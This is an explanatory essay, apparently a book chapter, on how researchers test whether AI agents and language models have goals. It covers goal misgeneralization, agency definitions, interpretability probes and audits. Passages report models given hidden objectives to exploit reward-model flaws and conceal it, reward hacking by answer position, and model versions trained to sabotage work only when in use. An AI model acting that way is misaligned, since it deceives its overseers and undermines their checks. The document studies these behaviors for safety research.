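*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on trained neural networks that is much like moving the charger. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

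Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. The reward function was correct throughout, but "collects the coin" and "goes to the end" described the same behavior in every training level.

A success rate alone would have hidden the problem, because a character running through a level often bumps into the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that with the coin moved, an agent trained in the same way got it in 59.13 percent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

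Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out what the agent was heading for. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there or come back to it. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and continued right. The agent therefore looks more like a version of machine A that can jump over obstacles than like machine C.

During training, a part of the network called the critic estimates how much reward lies ahead, and the part that chooses moves learns from those estimates. The critic gave its highest values to positions near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. But the agent walked past the position with the highest rating. By the working definition, the critic's ratings weren't an internal objective of the finished agent, because the agent didn't use them to choose its moves.

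The researchers say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. Their formal definition uses a method from Orseau and colleagues to classify behavior as that of an agent or a device. In a small grid, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a probability above 99.9 percent of being an agent, while a policy that had memorized one route and then got stuck had a probability of only about 7 percent. This distinguishes pursuing the wrong goal from failing altogether, but the method uses only the paths the policies took, not what produced them.

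In another of their experiments, an agent learned to collect keys and open chests, with reward only for the chests. It went on to gather far more keys than it could use, and sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying. Another agent had learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time.

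More varied training reduces the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels reduced it greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why ordinary training may not correct the error. Suppose only one training level in 1,000 has the coin away from the end. An agent that ignores coins loses at most 10 points in that level, which lowers its average by at most 0.01, so training for the highest average does little to change its behavior. The paper proposes training to minimize the largest expected loss in any kind of level, because that loss stays the same however rare the level is. The paper proves that this prevents goal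 misgeneralization if training gets close enough to the minimum, but the designers still have to include levels where the two goals differ.

Later work has also looked for patterns in what agents pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object with a particular color and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on another object. The researchers offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, ran 100 mazes for each pair, and gave every object a score s such that

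$$\Pr(x\text{ before }y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_x-s_y)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted, for 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would reach more often. Training did not require this consistency, since the agents had only ever had one object to find. Shape generally mattered more than color, unlike in the experiment with the yellow gem. Agents were still somewhat drawn to features of the first object after training on the second, so two agents with the same latest goal could behave differently because of their histories.

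These scores help predict an agent's choices in new mazes, which a fitted utility function does not always do. They could still describe a network that steers toward whatever looks most like a cross, much as machine B steers toward light.

Something similar happens in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but the models learned to choose answers by position. Further training on questions without this pattern reversed the change, though unevenly.

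These experiments moved the coin without changing its value, so none of them is an outcome revaluation. An agent like the one in CoinRun cannot learn after training that coins have become worthless, but a language model can read this in a prompt. The experiments that changed what versions of o3 believed a grader would reward are therefore closer to the test on rats.

### Would the policy change if its effects did?

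Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use the idea behind such experiments to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

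$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.675+0.025=0.7$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Changing q to 0.1 reverses these numbers, and so does changing p to 0.25, which would make the mouse slip most of the time. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change should switch to the left in both cases.

The experimenter can then test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake. She makes the cheese's arrival independent of where the mouse ends up, then changes how slippery the ice is. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. This test separates means from ends, which the score by MacDermott and colleagues could not do. But the result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If she leaves out the cheese, the procedure will label position as what the mouse values.

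Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies every decision and every goal under certain assumptions. The most demanding assumptions are that the experimenter can change how each variable depends on the others, that agents find out about these changes, and that they always respond optimally. MacDermott and colleagues add that someone has to label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the rules that govern them, and that the result is a yes or no rather than a degree of goal-directedness.

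"Find out" can include learning by trial and error. After each change, the mouse may go through many rounds before its policy settles and the experimenter examines it. A rat with a pure habit would also pass, because it stops pressing after enough bad pellets. Adams and Dickinson's test is stricter because it allows no practice after the change.

Whether something counts as an agent under this definition also depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an ordinary thermostat keeps working as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most policies trained by reinforcement learning. The finished network doesn't adapt, but training would have produced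 a different network in a different world. By this standard, the training process that produced the CoinRun agent was aiming at the coin, even though the agent itself ran past it.

Machine C counts as an agent even when we ignore its designers because, unlike Machines A and B, it adapts to swapped wires if its map shows the swap.

### What competence implies

Behavior can sometimes reveal more about a system's internals than most of the results so far suggest. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its policy must contain an accurate model of how its environment works, and that we can extract this model by observing what the agent does when given different goals.

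The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, it has at least two actions, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent receives a goal as an input and responds to each goal and history with a definite action. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. We can then estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

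$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the slippery corridor, pressing right in cell 4 reaches the charger with probability 0.8, and the machine can now leave the charger and try again. If it can handle sequences of 101 subgoals and δ is 0.1, our estimate will be within 0.06 of the true probability. Even if an agent reaches only a tenth of the best success rate, our estimate will be within 0.02 if the agent can handle sequences of 10,001 subgoals.

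The method resembles the one that found Ana's utility for the concert ticket. We let the machine choose between two goals, docking in more than k of its next 100 attempts or docking in k or fewer, and have it signal its choice with its first move. A competent machine should choose "more than k" when k is 70 and "k or fewer" when k is 90. It will switch at around 80, so we can infer that an attempt succeeds about 80 percent of the time.

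This is much stronger than a representation theorem. Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random, but the assignment isn't evidence of what the agent has learned. In their theorem, the agent could not succeed as often as it does without information about the real environment. They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out, but the average error in the recovered model was still low and shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

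The theorem requires long goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal concerning only the next step even when no one can infer anything about the transition probabilities from its policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes other requirements, extending the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random, and to agents that are competent at fewer goals.

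### Why a world model is not yet a goal

Like machine C's map, a world model recovered by this theorem could serve opposite goals. Richens and colleagues must already know the goal to recover the world model, whereas inverse reinforcement learning uses a world model to look for the goal. Their agent pursues whatever goal we give it, and the theorem doesn't cover what it would do if we gave it none.

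The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not how the agent uses it. Even an enormous lookup table would meet the theorem's conditions if its entries made it competent at enough goals, and we could then recover the transition probabilities from those entries.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that answers questions about the weather, including some about facts its developers can't observe. The AI could be an honest agent that reports what it believes, or an agent that reports whatever the developers would judge to be true. If the developers' judgments are correct throughout training, both agents give the same answers and earn the same rewards. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback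 about behavior is certain to produce the honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct.

The difference between the two agents might appear only later. Suppose a wind gauge jams at zero and both agents know it, but the developers still trust the gauge. The honest agent says the wind is blowing, and the other says the air is calm. Both know how the weather works and how the gauge failed, so we couldn't tell which agent we had by checking whether its model of the world was correct.

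## Looking for goals inside neural networks and brains

An accurate model of the world can serve opposite goals, so researchers looking for a goal inside a system need to find more than what the system knows. This would be easy in machine C, because its builder could point to where it stores its target. But nobody labels the parts of a trained neural network. It turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and the activity of each layer is a long list of numbers. We need to decide what would count as a goal before we look for one in those numbers.

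### What makes a state a representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) gives three conditions for saying that activity in a network represents some property of the input. The activity must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do its task, and it must be possible for the activity to misrepresent the property. Harding also explains how to test each condition.

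To test for information, we train a probe on the network's activity and see how well it predicts the property for new inputs. Write Z for the property, h for the activity, H for uncertainty and I for the information that h carries about Z. Then

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)\;\ge\;H(Z)-\text{the probe's average loss}$$

Suppose a charger is equally likely to be on a machine's left or right, which is one bit of uncertainty. If a probe reading the machine's internal activity is always 90 percent confident in its answer and is right 90 percent of the time, its average loss is 0.47 bits, so the activity carries at least 0.53 bits of information about the charger's side.

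To test whether a system uses information about a property, we have to change the system's activity. We blur that information, leave the rest alone as far as possible, and check whether the output gets worse in the way we would expect. In one of Harding's examples, a language model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If the model uses the information that the subject is singular, blurring that information might change the probabilities to 50 percent each. A switch from "is" to "was" could also make the output worse, but it wouldn't show that the model was using the subject's grammatical number.

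We can test for misrepresentation by changing a model's activity and seeing whether that corrects a mistake. For example, a model might classify "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its activity marks "waltzes" as a verb. If we change the activity to mark the word as a noun and the model then classifies the sentence as grammatical, we have found the misrepresentation that caused the mistake.

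Not everyone accepts all three conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation condition and objects that Harding makes representation depend on a particular task, which limits what it can explain. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also considers the misrepresentation condition redundant, but adds coherence and uniformity as requirements for a state to count as a belief.

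The three conditions are too weak to identify goals. Machine C's map meets all of them, since it carries information about where the charger is, C uses it to choose a route, and it can be wrong. An internal objective must also represent an outcome as something to bring about, which the map does not do. The third condition, that the state can be wrong, fits objectives awkwardly, because a target isn't false just because the machine hasn't reached it. A target can be wrong only by some outside standard, such as what the designers intended.

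### Reading activity and changing it

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between two claims about a feature, that it can be read from a network's activity and that later steps of the computation use it. A probe alone can't establish the second. Suppose we give machine A a camera and a memory chip that records where the charger is, but connect the chip to nothing else. A probe could read the charger's position perfectly from the chip, but A would keep stepping right because the chip has no effect on its movement.

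A network can contain information it doesn't use because that information is correlated with something it does use. A large probe may also compute the answer itself from other information in the network's activity. Researchers therefore keep probes small and compare them with probes trained on the input alone. The CoinRun agent discussed earlier had a readable signal that it didn't use, since it ran past the position its own critic rated highest.

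Activation patching tests more directly whether a network uses particular internal activity to produce its output. An experimenter runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies some of the activity from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's output changes to match the first's. If activity from a run with the charger on the left makes a machine go left when the charger is on the right, that activity helps steer the machine.

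When an edit redirects a system, it shows that the system uses whatever we edited, but we may have edited its information about the world instead of its goal. For example, we could send machine C left by changing its target to "reach cell 1", or by changing its map so that the charger appears in cell 1. Machine B, which has no target, would go left if we fed a current into its left light sensor.

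### Cheese in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5-by-5 area. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, and a formula based on three distances predicted its choice 82.4 percent of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese still helped predict the choice after they accounted for the number of steps. Walls make straight-line distance a poor guide to the length of a route, so the network's behavior looks more like attraction to nearby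 cheese than a comparison of routes.

About halfway through the network, the activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that lines up with the maze. In 11 of these channels, the researchers saw high values wherever the cheese was. They then replaced the values in those channels with values from other mazes. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behavior mainly, though not only, through the position of the cheese.

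Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers to 5.5 was often enough to send the network to the matching part of the maze. The researchers measured this by the typical probability of each step along the direct path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese. The network was harder to send to squares far from the route to the top right corner.

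Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but the evidence fits a map at least as well. They also recorded how the activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the difference a second time didn't make the network more likely to go to the cheese. We would expect this from a signal that cheese is present, whereas adding to a signal for how strongly to pursue cheese should probably increase the pursuit. The later layers turn the signal into a move toward the cheese, and the edits left the weights of those layers unchanged. The network could therefore be much like machine B, with a cheese detector in place of light sensors.

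### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban well even though its designers gave it no model of the game. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. The network updates this memory three times before each move.

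The researchers trained probes to predict two things about every square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could be "never". Probes that used the network's memory for a single square did far better than probes that used the board itself. Together, the memory probes' predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait for five moves at the start, these routes matched its later moves more closely.

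To see whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short way and a long way to the solution. Each probe has a list of weights w<sub>k</sub> for each answer k, and the researchers added these weights to the memory g for a square:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

They wrote "never" along the short way and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The edit succeeded if the network then solved the level the long way. As a comparison, they made edits of similar size with weights from untrained probes. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type, in percent:

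| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, untrained probe | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The routes are plans in a full sense, since they concern moves the network hasn't made yet and changing the routes changes those moves. They also appeared during training at about the time the network began to benefit from extra thinking time.

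Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a network of the same design and found that they could read its plans without probes. Of the 96 channels in its memory, 59 hold pieces of routes. For example, a high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for 37 randomly chosen route channels.

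Editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed its move in 53.2 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent for edits based on a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes also putting weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan. For box movements, the difference was small, with 86.3 percent for channel edits and 82.5 percent for probe-based edits.

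The researchers could also see how the network builds a plan. Its weights extend routes square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. If two routes compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network could solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

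Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, with a search and an objective of its own. They regard the values in the route channels as the network's estimate of how good each push is. These estimates differ from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for every step. The channels do not account for the length of a route, and the network usually takes the shorter route only because its two ends meet sooner. The researchers exploited this to get the network to take the longer of two routes.

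The evidence for a search is very strong, but whether the network has an internal objective depends on how we read "explicitly represented". The network represents outcomes such as "push this box right from here" and then brings them about, so each step of the plan is a small, short-lived internal objective. The overall aim of getting every box onto a target is harder to locate. Some channels mark the target squares, but a map would mark them too. The squares act as destinations because the weights start routes from them, and there may be no separate state that we could replace to give the network a different aim. I would call this a learned planner with its final goal built into its weights, except that the weights also work through the marks on the target squares.

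### A language model's map of a grid

The internal activity of a language model doesn't line up as neatly with a board. Arghal and colleagues also looked inside GPT-OSS-20B, the model that went off course to collect useless keys. Its prompt contained a grid written out in symbols and an instruction to reach the goal square. They trained probes to predict what was in each cell of the grid from the model's activity just before it began its written reasoning.

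Linear probes identified only 39.1 percent of cells in 11-by-11 grids, while probes with an extra layer identified 75.7 percent. The resulting map usually marked several cells near the true goal as the goal and left out many walls, but the best estimates from it of where the agent and the goal were located were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest grids.

Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense on this map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9 percent were optimal on the decoded one, which suggests that the mistakes often came from a poor map rather than the lack of a goal. But some mistakes would look optimal on an inaccurate map by chance, because two of the four moves are often equally good when nothing blocks the way. The real grid also predicted the model's behavior better than the decoded map did, with about 87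 percent of all moves optimal on the real grid and 82.5 percent on the decoded one. We would expect the reverse if the model were acting on exactly the map that the probe found, so the model most likely has better information than the probe can read.

The model's activity also contained traces of plans. A probe could predict the model's next move 66.5 percent of the time from activity after reasoning, up from 41.5 percent before it. Activity from before the reasoning was more informative about the longer term, but only weakly so. The probe used it to predict all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing.

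Patching was less encouraging. The researchers moved the agent or the goal so that the best move changed, then copied activity between the two versions at one of three layers. The model's move never changed in 456 attempts. It did change when they patched every layer at once, either at the symbols for the grid or at the point just before the answer. But replacing all the activity for the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so this doesn't tell us where any particular piece of information is. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is spread across layers, and leave the causal link between the map and the moves as an open problem.

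Even a successful patch would have involved only the position of the goal square. The aim of reaching that square came from the instructions, which were the same in both versions. The study found a rough map and the beginnings of a plan, but didn't test for a goal.

### A classifier trained on examples of goal-directedness

Instead of looking for a particular goal, we could train a classifier to recognize goal-directed systems in general. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare policies that are nearly optimal for sparse rewards, which depend on only a few states, with policies produced in some less goal-directed way. Sparse rewards should favor policies that look far ahead. If the classifier gives a policy π a probability p of coming from the first group, and the groups are equally common, its goal-directedness is

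$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{first group})}{P(\pi\mid\text{second group})}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

so a policy with a p of 0.8 scores 4.

In small random environments, how often a policy stayed in the same state was the most useful feature for telling optimized policies from random ones. This fits the theorem that most reward functions favor keeping options open, but a policy that followed a simple rule against staying in the same state would also score well on this measure.

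Xu and Rivera then trained versions of Llama-2-7B, an open-weight language model, on math problems. During training, they scored some versions on only one random token (a word or piece of a word) per text and others on every token. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds from the models' activity, even when the models had trained on a different set of problems. It placed models scored on ten tokens per text between the two.

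This shows that a probe can detect how a model was trained. It doesn't show that the probe detects goal-directedness, since nobody had established that models trained on one token per text pursue goals more than the others do. Those models also receive far less feedback from each text, and the probe could be detecting the effects of that instead. If training with a reward only at the charger produced both machine A and machine C, they would get the same label. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly describe such methods as collecting examples of systems with goals and hoping that the probe learns to generalize from them. That hope is reasonable only if we already know which examples have goals.

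### Hidden objectives that researchers planted

Researchers can get examples with a known answer by building them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes this kind of audit as a systematic investigation of whether a seemingly well-behaved model is pursuing hidden, misaligned objectives.

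The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model was first trained on invented documents describing 52 of these flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It was then trained to exploit most of them and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the objective through a mix of analyzing the model's internal activity, giving it unusual prompts and searching its training data.

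Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built and published a similar model based on Llama 3.3 70B. They left five of the flaws out of its practice, so it had encountered these only in the documents, but it exploited them anyway. A set of separate habits, each learned by practicing on one flaw, would not explain this. The result is good evidence that the model had learned something more general, such as "do what reward models rate highly", and was applying what it had read.

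The replication also looked for this objective in the model's activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activity down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable subject. One feature was active when the model showed any of three flaws (recommending a movie for no reason, adding pointless decimals or urging people to vote) and when it read the documents describing the flaws. But in the original Llama model, the feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers also didn't report switching it off to see whether the behavior stopped, so by Harding's conditions they found information but didn't test whether the model uses it.

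In a later, larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. The investigator could make ten guesses. Using only ordinary conversation, it identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool had a second model write many varied openings for the target to complete, which raised the figure to 58 percent without reading the target's internal activity.

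Tools that read or changed a model's internal activity did less well. On the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from documents, five such tools raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and a tool meant to push models toward honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3 percent. This was partly because the investigator often underused a tool or failed to draw the right conclusion from its results, so a better investigator might get more out of the same tools.

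Auditors can also succeed in these audits without finding a goal representation, because they only have to describe the behavior correctly. Some of the 14 behaviors, such as flattery and self-promotion, could easily be habits rather than goals.

### Values in the brain

Neuroscientists have faced the same difficulty. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recordings from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. They estimated the value of each juice from the monkeys' choices. If a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple juice, for instance, a drop of grape is worth three of apple. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of one of the juices on offer, others varied with the value of the juice the monkey chose, and others responded only to which juice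 it chose. Their firing did not depend on which side a juice was on or which way the monkey had to move to get it.

These values were fitted to choices, just as Ana's 0.7 for the concert ticket was. The recordings show that neurons carry information about the fitted values, but they don't show whether the monkey chooses by comparing such values. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that it may not. They suggested that brains may not use a common scale of value for choice by default, and that animals may instead learn directly what to do or rely on simple rules. Even then, the activity of a neuron that reflected how strongly a monkey tended to choose grape juice would rise and fall with the fitted value of grape juice, because the economist calculated that value from the same tendency.

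In 2020, Padoa-Schioppa and other colleagues reported that stimulating this area with weak electrical currents biased monkeys' choices in predictable ways. This is strong evidence that activity there affects choice, and stronger than recordings alone provide. It is less clear what the activity represents, since a current that strengthened a learned tendency to choose one option could have a similar effect.

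Hayden and Niv's argument is about values, and an animal could have goals without them, just as Machine C has a target but no values. A rat that stops pressing a lever because the food has made it ill must represent the food in some way, but it needn't assign the food a value on a common scale with everything else it might want.

### Goals without a fixed place

Most of these searches look for one state in one place, but a goal might be spread across several. Suppose machine C kept nine copies of its target and followed the majority. An experimenter who changed only one copy at a time would see no effect and might conclude that none of them mattered. The failure of single-layer patches in GPT-OSS-20B could have a similar explanation, and the maze network evidently tracks cheese in more places than the 11 channels. A failed edit is weak evidence that a goal is absent. But someone who claims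 that a goal is spread through a network still has to find a combined edit that changes it, because otherwise the claim would fit every result.

A goal may also be active only in some situations. The maze network is drawn to the cheese in some layouts and to the corner in others. Anthropic has trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and they generally do so only when Anthropic is using them. Whatever drives the sabotage may be inactive in other conversations, so a search based on those conversations could miss it.

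A language model's goal is often in its prompt. Before GPT-OSS-20B processes its instructions, it may contain nothing about reaching the square marked G, only a general ability to follow instructions. Afterward, some of its activity may represent reaching that square as its objective. To find such a temporary objective, we would have to compare the model's activity on the same grid under different instructions, because moving the goal square changes the map but not the instructions.
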